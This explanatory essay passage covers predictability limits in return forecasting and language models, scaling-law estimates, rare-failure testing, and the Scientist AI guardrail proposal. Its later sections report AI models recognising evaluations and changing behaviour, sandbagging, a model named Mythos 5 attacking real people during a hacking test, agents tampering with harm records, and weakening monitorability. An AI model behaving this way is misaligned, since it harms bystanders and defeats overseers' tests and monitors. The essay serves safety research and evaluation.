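Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the same standard predictors in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their complex models failed to beat the historical average return, and shrinking the coefficients more brought the forecasts closer to that average. Theory predicts this if the inputs contain no signal. They attribute the earlier success of such models, reported by Kelly, Malamud and a co-author, to forecasts that happened to track the historical average.

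Failure to beat the average proves little about predictability, since a large learning gap would also cause it. Guo and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which models trained on the real predictors did not significantly outperform models trained on scrambled ones. Both sets of models had learned noise from past data, so a strong signal should have given the real predictors an advantage. But the training windows in their main comparison covered only 12, 60 or 120 months, which may be too short for the advantage to show. Repeating the test with the 57 years of training data that Chen and colleagues used would be a better check on the 9 and 19 percent figures.

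### Two worlds with the same calm records

If the signal is stable, more months of data reduce the learning gap. But Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, proves that more data may not help at all when the market switches between calm and crisis and the model learns only from calm days.

Suppose that on 40 percent of crisis days a large fund has just had to sell its holdings, which never happens in calm times. The next day, prices always recover in world A and always fall further in world B. The worlds are otherwise identical, so their records from calm times are the same. If one day in ten is a crisis day while the predictor is in use, 4 percent of all days in that period follow such a sale.

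A model that predicts recovery makes no extra errors in world A but is wrong on an extra 4 percent of days in world B. A model that predicts further falls has the opposite result. Tossing a coin after each sale costs 2 percent in either world, and no method can guarantee less:

smallest guaranteed loss = ½ × chance of a crisis day × share of crisis days of the new kind.

This formula doesn't depend on the number of calm days in the record, so a thousand years of calm data would be no better than ten. But the loss isn't irreducible, because someone who knew which world they were in would avoid it entirely. Young's proof about a bit that the training region never reveals uses the same idea.

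The formula describes the worst case for a learner with no other knowledge. A trader who gives world A a 90 percent chance, based on an understanding of markets, would predict recovery and expect to lose 0.4 percent, but would still lose the full 4 percent if world B were the real one.

### What a few crises are worth

If forced sales always have the same effect, the first one in the record reveals which world it is, and the loss disappears. In a noisier version, prices recover after 55 percent of sales in world A and 45 percent in world B. After 100 independent sales, the observed share of recoveries still has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the record usually points to the right world but can point to the wrong one. Worlds that differ less take longer to tell apart, but confusing them also causes a smaller loss. Poudel shows that the worst-case loss therefore shrinks in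 proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of independent crisis observations, so halving the loss takes four times as many observations.

Independent observations are scarce because crises last many days and the days within a crisis are alike. If a calm day has a 1 percent chance of leading to a crisis and a crisis day has a 4 percent chance of leading back to calm, 2,000 trading days (about eight years) provide only ten independent blocks by the cautious count in Poudel's proof.

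A model that has seen crises can still do worse in use if they become more common. For a fixed model, Poudel gives the exact change in its error rate:

change = (crisis share in use − crisis share in training) × (error rate in crises − error rate in calm).

For example, if a model is wrong on 45 percent of calm days and 55 percent of crisis days, and the share of crisis days rises from 10 to 30 percent, its error rate rises by 2 percentage points.

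Poudel tested this on ten share indices from 2000 to 2025, training five kinds of model on eight years of data and testing them on the next two. When Poudel used the true crisis share of the test years, the predicted size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual size. Some of that correlation is built in, since both quantities include the same difference in crisis shares. When Poudel estimated the future share from the training years, the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, because eight years of data did not show how common crises would be in the next two.

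### Which data would help

More data of the same kind would eventually solve the learning problem, but in finance that can take a very long time. By the p/(T − p) rule, a regression with 100 inputs needs 10,100 months of data, or more than 800 years, to bring L down to 0.01. Traders and a changing economy would alter the signal long before then, so the error is unavoidable in practice even though it is not irreducible.

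Evidence about crises helps with the two-world problem, while extra data from calm periods does not. That evidence may come from other countries' markets if forced sales work the same way there, just as a weather model can learn about rain in Dubai from storms elsewhere. Traders can also rely less on a model once conditions become unfamiliar. In Poudel's data, a classifier could tell calm days from crisis days with about 96 percent accuracy. The task was easy because the crisis labels depended partly on recent volatility, which was also one of the inputs. Still, a trader could use such a classifier to reduce bets when a crisis begins, without knowing whether prices will recover.

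## Language models: the limit on text prediction and rare failures in use

Financial records are too short to show how much of the variation in returns is predictable. Language models, by contrast, learn from trillions of words. Their error falls so smoothly as they grow that developers extrapolate the curve to estimate the error that would remain with unlimited data and computing power. These estimates are much less certain than the smooth curves make them look. Even a model that is close to the limit on average can fail badly in rare situations, so measuring how often it will do something dangerous requires separate tests.

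### The error that remains

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train it to lower its log loss on the token that followed. To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability should go to "Paris". After "My favourite colour is", even the best possible predictor has to divide it among several colours, because different writers continue differently. The average of this remaining uncertainty is the irreducible log loss of text. Developers estimate it by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula

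L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where L is the log loss, N is the number of adjustable weights in the network (its parameters) and D is the number of tokens it learned from. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too small a network, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little text. Both are learning error. As N and D grow, they shrink towards zero and only E is left.

The best-known estimate of E is 1.69 nats per token, where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. This is the uncertainty of choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens, since e^1.69 is about 5.4. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the estimate in 2022 after training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, and they used the results to design a larger model, Chinchilla.

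Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of these training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart. Their fit gave an E of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original formula gives a learning error of 0.23 nats per token and the corrected one gives 0.16. Almost a third of the error that had seemed avoidable is therefore counted as unavoidable after the correction.

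### Why estimates of E differ

E depends heavily on the curve that researchers choose. In Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a team at Meta added one number, k, to the formula:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k.

When k is 1, this is the old formula. On two large sets of training runs, the best k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and E fell sharply. The table shows these results alongside four estimates from the Chinchilla runs, including two from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026). The three sets of runs used different data, so only figures from the same set can be compared.

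| Training runs | Fit | E |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Original, 2022 | 1.69 |
| Chinchilla, 240 runs | Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla, 217 runs | Comparing logarithms of the losses | 1.89 |
| Chinchilla, 217 runs | Comparing the losses themselves | 1.91 |
| SK-Grid | Old formula | 1.75 |
| SK-Grid | With k | 1.14 |
| Farseer | Old formula | 0.45 |
| Farseer | With k | 0.03 |

When the team fitted both formulas to the smaller SK-Grid runs and used them to predict the largest ones, the average error was 5.2 percent with the old formula and 0.7 percent with the new one. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data don't show whether the loss has a high floor or is slowly approaching a low one. Videau and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the Farseer text is almost perfectly predictable.

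Even with the formula fixed, different values for its constants can fit the data almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and looked for alternatives that fitted at least as well as the result of the standard method. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest amount of computing in each set, the estimates of how much computing a given loss would require differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. This is partly because the standard method misses the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

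E also depends on how a program splits the text into tokens. *Byte Language Models* (2026) proves that any reversible split leaves a text's total entropy unchanged. Suppose a text of 1,000 bytes has an entropy of 600 bits. If its tokens average four bytes, E is 2.4 bits per token, or 1.66 nats. If they average five bytes, E is 3 bits, or 2.08 nats. E is higher with longer tokens because the same entropy is divided among fewer of them, not because the text is harder to predict. Bits per byte are therefore a better unit for comparing models.

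Some kinds of text are also more predictable than others. Clinical records often follow templates, and *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the next token in them is noticeably less uncertain, given the few tokens before it, than in ordinary web text. The preceding text is the model's information set, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how uncertainty about the next token falls as that text gets longer. Different kinds of model converge on the same curve, which suggests the curve is a property of the text.

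A loss that a model has already achieved, like a good forecasting score, puts an upper limit on irreducible error, so it is firmer evidence than an extrapolation. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), the best model tested, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte with 512 bytes of context. The extrapolated minimum loss was 0.593. If that estimate is right, only 7 percent of the model's loss was avoidable, or about 0.12 nats per four-byte token.

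### What theory adds

In July 2026, Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, tried to derive the limit and the scaling law from first principles. Call the prompt X and the intended answer Y. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the prompt removes. The model's output depends only on the prompt and on random choices unrelated to Y. It therefore can't contain more information about the intended answer than the prompt does, however large the model is.

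Suppose someone asks when the next train leaves but doesn't say which way they are going. No model can determine from the prompt alone which of the two possible answers the person needs. If the system can look up the person's ticket, the ceiling on accuracy rises. Majumdar calls this part of the gap between the ceiling and perfect accuracy resolvable, and proves that extra context can't raise the ceiling by more than that part. The rest of the gap is subjective, as when readers disagree about which ending suits a story.

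This theorem is sound but limits less than its title suggests. A programmer's request may have thousands of correct solutions that differ only in the names of variables, so the next token is uncertain even though every version works. Majumdar treats equivalent answers as one, so the ceiling depends on what counts as equivalent. A model that reached E exactly would still be uncertain which words a writer would choose, but many of the alternatives would be harmless, so E is not a rate of mistakes.

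The scaling law rests on stronger assumptions. Majumdar assumes that the statistical links between different parts of a text weaken according to a power law, and that a network learns them much as a simpler method, kernel ridge regression, would. The result is

L = E + the larger of A/N^a and B/D^b.

With this formula, more data hardly helps a model that is too small. Majumdar presents the older sum as the special case in which the two terms are balanced. But the sum of two equal terms is twice their maximum, so A and B can't have the same values in both formulas.

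The Meta results allow a rough test of the sum against Majumdar's formula. When a model's size and data are balanced, so that either shortage alone would cause the same excess loss, both together cause twice that excess under the sum and no more than that excess under Majumdar's formula. In the Meta formula the factor is 2^k, which is between 1.24 and 1.37 for the SK-Grid and Farseer fits. Those runs are closer to Majumdar's formula but don't match it. On the original Chinchilla data, k was closer to 1, which favours the sum.

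Majumdar also shows how errors build up in long answers. If each token has at least a 0.1 percent chance of being unacceptable, an answer of 1,000 tokens has at most a 37 percent chance of containing no unacceptable token. Majumdar assumes here that later text never repairs an earlier mistake, but also proves that the chance of an acceptable answer falls more slowly with length when a checker catches and fixes errors along the way.

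### What a small average excess leaves open

Suppose a model is so good that its average excess loss, the part above the irreducible loss, is only 0.01 nats per token. The excess in any one context is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true chances of the next token and the model's probabilities. It is never negative, so good predictions elsewhere can't cancel a bad one, and the excess in dangerous contexts can't contribute more than the whole average:

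share of dangerous contexts × average excess in them ≤ 0.01.

If one context in 10,000 is dangerous, an overall average excess of 0.01 nats allows an average excess of up to 0.01/0.0001 = 100 nats in the dangerous contexts. If only one continuation were possible in such a context, an excess of 100 nats would mean that the model gave it a probability of about 4 in 10^44. The overall average therefore puts almost no limit on how badly the model can predict in these contexts.

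Much smaller errors can be dangerous too. Suppose the next token in each of these contexts is the answer to whether an action will cause harm. The true chance of "yes" is 50 percent, but the model gives it 0.1 percent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 percent lets the action through. The excess in each context is 0.5 log(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.999), or 2.8 nats. Since these contexts make up only one in 10,000, making this mistake in all of them adds 0.00028 nats to the average, less than 3 percent of the allowance of 0.01.

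The inequality can also guarantee that the average excess in the dangerous contexts is at most 0.01 nats, but only if the overall average excess is at most one millionth of a nat. Nobody could confirm that from a model's loss, because the excess is the loss minus E, and E is not known precisely enough. Estimates of E from the Chinchilla runs alone range from 1.69 to 1.91, a spread about twenty times as large as even the 0.01 nats.

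In use, the mix of contexts also changes. Let t(x) be the share of context x in training and u(x) its share in use. If no context is more than w times as common in use as in training, then

average excess in use = Σ u(x) × excess(x) ≤ w × Σ t(x) × excess(x),

which is w times the average in training. Suppose the dangerous contexts rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100, so w is 100. The average excess can then rise from 0.01 to as much as 1 nat, which happens if all of it was in the dangerous contexts from the start.

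This bound requires the true chances after each context to stay the same, so it covers covariate shift but not concept shift. It is also useless for a context that never occurred in training, because w is then infinite. Such contexts can easily arise, since attackers look for unusual prompts that make a model fail, and a model that writes a long answer soon works from its own text, while its training text mostly came from people. The same reasoning applies to any predictor judged by its average log loss, including one trained to approximate a posterior, the probabilities that follow from prior beliefs and the data.

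### A million clean tests

A low average loss can't rule out dangerous failures, so evaluators also have to test for them directly. If a model fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so after n tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

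A million clean tests lower the bound to three in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The real number may be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the evaluators would need three billion clean tests.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they have the same mix of situations as real use, and that the evaluators notice every failure. A thousand rewordings of one question give much less evidence than a thousand separate questions, just as a thousand days from one financial crisis give less evidence than a thousand days from many crises. If some situations are up to w times as common in use as in the tests, the bound rises to 3w/n. If w is 10, a million tests without a failure are consistent with up to 30,000 failures in a billion uses.

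### Forecasting from near misses

The 3/n rule treats all passed tests the same, although some come much closer to failure than others. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt it refuses once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences between prompts to forecast failures that nobody has yet seen.

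They start by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. For large n, they assume that

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−s).

This comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. To find c and s, they take the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, plot −log(−log p) for each against the logarithm of the share of queries with a probability at least as high, and fit a straight line. They then extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

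Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in n. The worst query in 10,000 should then produce the behaviour about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. Someone who asked each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

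For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then calculated how likely several versions of Anthropic's Claude were to give one particular harmful answer. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases.

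Across all the sample sizes tested, 72 percent of forecasts were off by no more than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Still, the method beat a simpler one that assumed a bell curve for all the scores. It underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

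The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of misuse, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that would indicate such instructions. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query's probability of eliciting such an answer would exceed one half. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in a real task.

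Risk can also accumulate across many queries that are each nearly safe. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each query has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 queries is 63 percent. A developer who only looked for individual prompts that reliably break the model would miss this risk.

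The method relies on only the ten worst queries in a sample, so a different sample can give a quite different forecast. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion uses requires six. They also drew the test queries and the simulated queries in use from the same source, so they did not test how the method performs when the queries change, as happens when attackers replace prompts that fail. If one query in a million contains a phrase that triggers the behaviour every time, a sample of 1,000 will probably include no such query, and its ten worst queries may contain no hint of the trigger.

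### Predicting where a model will fail

An evaluator may not need an overall failure rate if the failures are confined to recognisable situations. In *Predictable artificial intelligence* (January 2026), Zhou, Casares and colleagues argued that developers should prioritise predicting where a system will work. Their example is six self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5 percent of journeys. One system's success can be predicted fairly well from how winding the road is, so its owner can avoid winding roads. That makes it much safer to use than another of the six, whose success follows no simple pattern in either how winding the road is or how foggy it is.

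Zhou and colleagues measure a system's predictability by the best score, such as the Brier score, that any predictor with a given amount of computing power can achieve in forecasting whether the system will succeed. For a self-driving car, the forecaster only has to predict whether the car will arrive safely, which is easier than predicting every turn of the wheel, though some chance remains. Their framework doesn't show how well such forecasts work for language models on unfamiliar tasks. A forecaster trained on test results will also be wrong if the system behaves differently in use than in tests.

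### When a model suspects a test

Unlike the weather, which is the same whether or not anyone checks the forecast, a language model may behave differently when it is tested. The test is the model's input, and it may contain signs that it is a test, such as an invented company or an overly convenient opportunity to misbehave. If these signs change the model's behavior, the tests no longer represent real use. This is a form of distribution shift, because such signs are much more common in tests than in real use.

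Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has found such changes in its own models, which in some scenarios recognised an evaluation and altered their behaviour. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that the company's models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model could also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging.

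Suppose a model passes a million tests without failing, but suspects it is being tested in 900,000 of them. If it behaves well because of that suspicion, only the other 100,000 tests are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper bound on its failure rate in those cases is 3/100,000. If it never suspects a test in real use, this bound allows 30,000 failures in a billion uses, instead of the 3,000 allowed if all million tests counted. The formula 3w/n gives the same bound, with w equal to 10 because unsuspecting cases make up 10 percent of the tests but 100 percent of uses. The bound is too low if the model sometimes suspects a test without mentioning it.

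A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. It can dismiss the suspicion and do what it would have done anyway, or it can behave worse. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they relied on. AISI researchers later reran the situation in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

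Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed the situation wasn't real. A model that attacks whenever it believes its targets are simulated is dangerous if it can mistake real targets for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence, because the model may be behaving well only because of that suspicion.

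More realistic tests would reduce the difference between tests and use. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company, but it acknowledges that it measures a model's suspicion that it is being tested imperfectly. Developers can also monitor the model in real use, which removes that difference because they check the cases that matter. The monitor is typically another AI system that reviews the model's actions and written reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). But monitoring may find a failure only after it has done harm, and it depends on being able to follow what the model is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

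## A safety argument that rests on an honest predictor

An AI system that learns by imitating people may pick up human aims along with human knowledge. One that learns from rewards may pursue them in ways its developers never intended. Some researchers therefore want to build powerful systems that only predict. Such a system would estimate what is true and what will happen, would have no aims, and could serve as the guardrail for an AI agent that people don't trust. The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its safety argument allows for mistakes by the predictor, but assumes that they will rarely combine to advance a harmful plan.

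### What training on prediction leaves open

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, ask how people could safely use a very capable model that only predicts. They think prediction is the easiest goal to train into a model because it is so simple. But a network that predicts its training text well could be a model of the world, a loose collection of rules of thumb, or a deceptive agent trying to gain power. These may give the same answers on familiar inputs and completely different ones on unfamiliar inputs. Hubinger and colleagues therefore conclude that developers can't safely use a model for anything if all they know is that they trained it to predict.

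Even a genuine predictor may predict something other than what we want to know. Suppose a model learns to predict what a security camera in a diamond vault will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the correct prediction is an image of a diamond. A language model has the same problem, because its "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet. It predicts what people write, which may differ from what is true.

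### A guardrail for theories that disagree

A guardrail needs an estimate of the chance of harm, but theories that fit the same data can give very different estimates. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares such theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. The average of their estimates is too low if the one who is right is in a minority that thinks harm is likely. The highest estimate never understates the chance of harm, but in a large committee someone will object to almost any action. The proposed rule therefore also uses each theory's posterior, its probability given the data.

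Suppose an AI agent that runs a city's waterworks proposes a new disinfectant. One theory, with a posterior of 0.98, is that the chemical leaves the pipes alone, and it puts the chance of poisoning residents at 0.001. The other, with a posterior of 0.02, is that the chemical corrodes old lead pipes, and it puts the chance at 0.5. The average is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.011,

so a guardrail with a limit of 5 percent would allow the change. The cautious rule multiplies each theory's posterior by its estimate of harm, selects the theory with the largest product, and then uses that theory's own estimate. The products are 0.00098 and 0.01, so the rule uses the corrosion theory's 0.5 and blocks the change.

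Evidence can reverse this. A test result that is twice as likely when the pipes are safe halves the odds of the corrosion theory. After four such results, the theory's posterior is about 0.0013, its product is the smaller one, and the rule's estimate falls to 0.001.

The proof is short. Let w be a theory's posterior and h its estimate of harm. The rule selects the theory with the largest product, so

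w(selected) × h(selected) ≥ w(true) × h(true).

Once the true theory has the largest posterior, h(selected) must be at least h(true), so the guardrail doesn't underestimate the danger. If the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, the true theory's posterior approaches 1, so it eventually becomes the largest, but the proof doesn't show when. If the chemical does corrode pipes but the first four tests happen to mislead, the guardrail will use 0.001 as the chance of harm when the true chance is 0.5.

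The true theory must also have a prior probability above zero. If none of the theories is true, the posterior concentrates on those closest to the truth, and the bound applies to their estimates of the probability of harm instead of the real probability of harm.

### When observations are not independent

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on its earlier actions and on a changing world. The true theory's posterior probability may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. Bengio and colleagues use the fact that the reciprocal of this posterior never rises on average. With a prior of 0.1, the reciprocal starts at 10, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 (a posterior of 0.005) is at most 10/200, or 5 percent. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ times the prior.

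A guardrail can therefore keep every theory that is still plausible by this standard and use the highest estimate of harm among them. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at all times. In the waterworks example, the corrosion theory stays in if α is 0.02 or less. If the true theory's prior is 0.1 and δ is 5 percent, α has to be below 0.005, so the guardrail keeps the corrosion theory and still uses a harm estimate of 0.5.

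This guarantee can make a guardrail almost useless. Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows the true theory's prior, and with many theories each prior is small. Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers and 1,024 theories about the payouts. The machine exploded if a payout was too high, so the most rewarding levers were also the most dangerous. If all the theories have equal priors, a 95 percent guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005.

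When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every lever, which prevented most explosions but also most of the reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few levers and the machine often exploded. When α was in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the simple average. Even a guardrail that used the true theory failed when its limit was 10 percent, because 25 pulls with a 10 percent risk each give a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

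The diamond problem also arises here. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two. If an agent tampers with the records, the new data will favour the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α is likely to keep both theories in the set until the first tampering. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block that first attempt.

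All these results assume the guardrail uses the exact posterior. In practice a neural network would have to approximate it, and the 2024 paper leaves the effect of the network's errors as an open problem.

### What Scientist AI learns

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues addressed that problem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In their design, a program first labels every statement in the training data. It treats measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations as facts, and records almost everything else as something somebody said. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes a statement that a certain website said so in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

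The network then learns to explain these records. When somebody makes a claim, the network must consider that the claim's truth may be the explanation, so it has to estimate the probability that the claim is true as well as the probability that people would make it. Users ask questions in the form reserved for facts. If this works, the answer is the probability that the diamond is in the vault, instead of what a person would say about it.

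The training target is the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement in question, x is the context, Dₙ is a fixed set of n labelled records, and P₀ is a broad prior that favours simpler causal models of the world. The training loss is zero only if the network gives the posterior probability for every query. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest because they depend on the prior and the data, and never on what the answer might bring about. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong.

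### Training that ignores consequences

Forecasts can change what they predict, as sepsis alerts do. If developers rewarded a network whenever its forecasts came true, it could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Scientist AI's training therefore excludes any signal that depends on the consequences of releasing an answer. This rules out both reinforcement learning on outcomes and choosing between versions of the network by their accuracy in use. To handle performative prediction, the network still treats its own answers as interventions and learns to predict their consequences.

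Bengio and colleagues also state the condition mathematically. If the prior can't distinguish two futures, swapping them should make no difference to training. In their example, a counter moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, limited to between 25 and 75 percent. Left and right are mirror images, so a predictor with this symmetry can't push the counter towards +5 from both sides. But it could push the counter towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The condition therefore excludes many hidden aims, but not all.

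Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe training as a path between two harmless points. It starts with a network with random weights, which is too incoherent to pursue anything, and leads toward the posterior, which has no preferences. The remaining danger is that the network acquires an aim during training.

### The bound

The guardrail in this design withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set amount compared with withholding it. People describe the harm in ordinary language, so they don't need the formal definition that proofs about a world model require.

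Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm too much overall, compared with giving no answers at all. They use the posterior to calculate that increase. They then prove that, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose all the networks that random starting weights could produce are sorted into narrow bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all the bands.

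If one network in a billion is dangerous in the worst band and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. But if training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing. The theorem is simple arithmetic, so the safety argument depends on the reasons for expecting both the fraction and the multiplier to be small.

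Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly. R_shell is especially hard to measure because it is the fraction of dangerous networks among randomly weighted networks in a low-loss band, and random weights almost never produce an accurate predictor. Researchers could search a narrow band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

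### Coordinated errors and chance errors

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm of the kind studied requires many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a mental-health chatbot whose every reply must pass the guardrail. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to send each of them 100 manipulative replies, so the guardrail would have to underestimate the danger 10,000 times. If 1 percent of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

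Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares this to the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 10^(−200). But Go programs win routinely because their training rewards winning. An outcome's rarity at the start of training is therefore no protection if a training signal leads to it, so the argument also needs training that ignores consequences.

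The figure of 10^(−20,000) depends on the errors being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. Errors with a common cause are much more likely to occur together. The table shows how the figure changes if the 10,000 errors have fewer separate causes, each affecting 1 percent of predictors.

| Separate causes | Fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^(−20,000) |
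| 100 | 10^(−200) |
| 5 | 10^(−10) |
| 1 | 0.01 |

If a guardrail has wrongly learned that growing emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, that one false belief would lead it to approve all 10,000 replies. Separately trained neural networks can share a mistake like this. Five weather models, for example, all predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken. Nothing in their training rewarded that error, but it arose each time from the way the network generalised from its data. If a similar error made a guardrail overlook a hazard, C_bad could be enormous even though training ignored consequences.

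Bengio and colleagues reply that most errors do not serve any particular harm. They give a geometric version of this argument. Think of a predictor's deviations from the posterior as an arrow with d independent directions, of which m matter for the harm. Among predictors with about the same loss, the arrows have about the same length. If they point in random directions, a share m/d of the squared length falls in the harmful directions on average. With q = m/d, the chance that the share reaches some larger value v is at most

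exp(−(d/2) × [v log(v/q) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − q))]).

If 100 of 10,000 directions matter, the average share is 1 percent, and the chance that it reaches 5 percent is less than 10^(−89).

Bengio and colleagues identify a weak point in this estimate too. If errors in the harmful directions hardly change the loss, predictors with the same loss can have large errors there, and the tiny probability no longer follows. Errors about rare dangers normally add little to the loss. In the earlier example, a language model gave a 50 percent danger a probability of 0.1 percent, which added only 0.00028 nats to the average loss because such contexts made up one in 10,000. Scientist AI's training must therefore give questions about harm a minimum share of the weight in the loss. If that share were 1 percent, the same mistake would add 0.028 nats, a hundred times as much. This penalizes a shared false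 belief about harm more heavily, but it doesn't show that training will find and correct it.

### Why unforeseeable events matter less than expected

A safety argument based on prediction can hold even though much is unpredictable. If nobody could foresee an event, the posterior misses it too, so a predictor that misses it has not deviated from its target and is not dangerous in the sense of the theorem. Such events also have no tendency to advance a plan.

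Suppose a guardrail correctly approves 10,000 actions that each have a 0.01 percent chance of causing an accident. The expected number of accidents is one, and this error is irreducible. If the accidents are independent, the chance of 100 or more is less than 10^(−158). A plan that needs 100 accidents, in the right places and order, can't rely on luck. Irreducible error causes scattered harm at roughly the expected rate, while the theorem is about harm that happens far more often than chance would predict.

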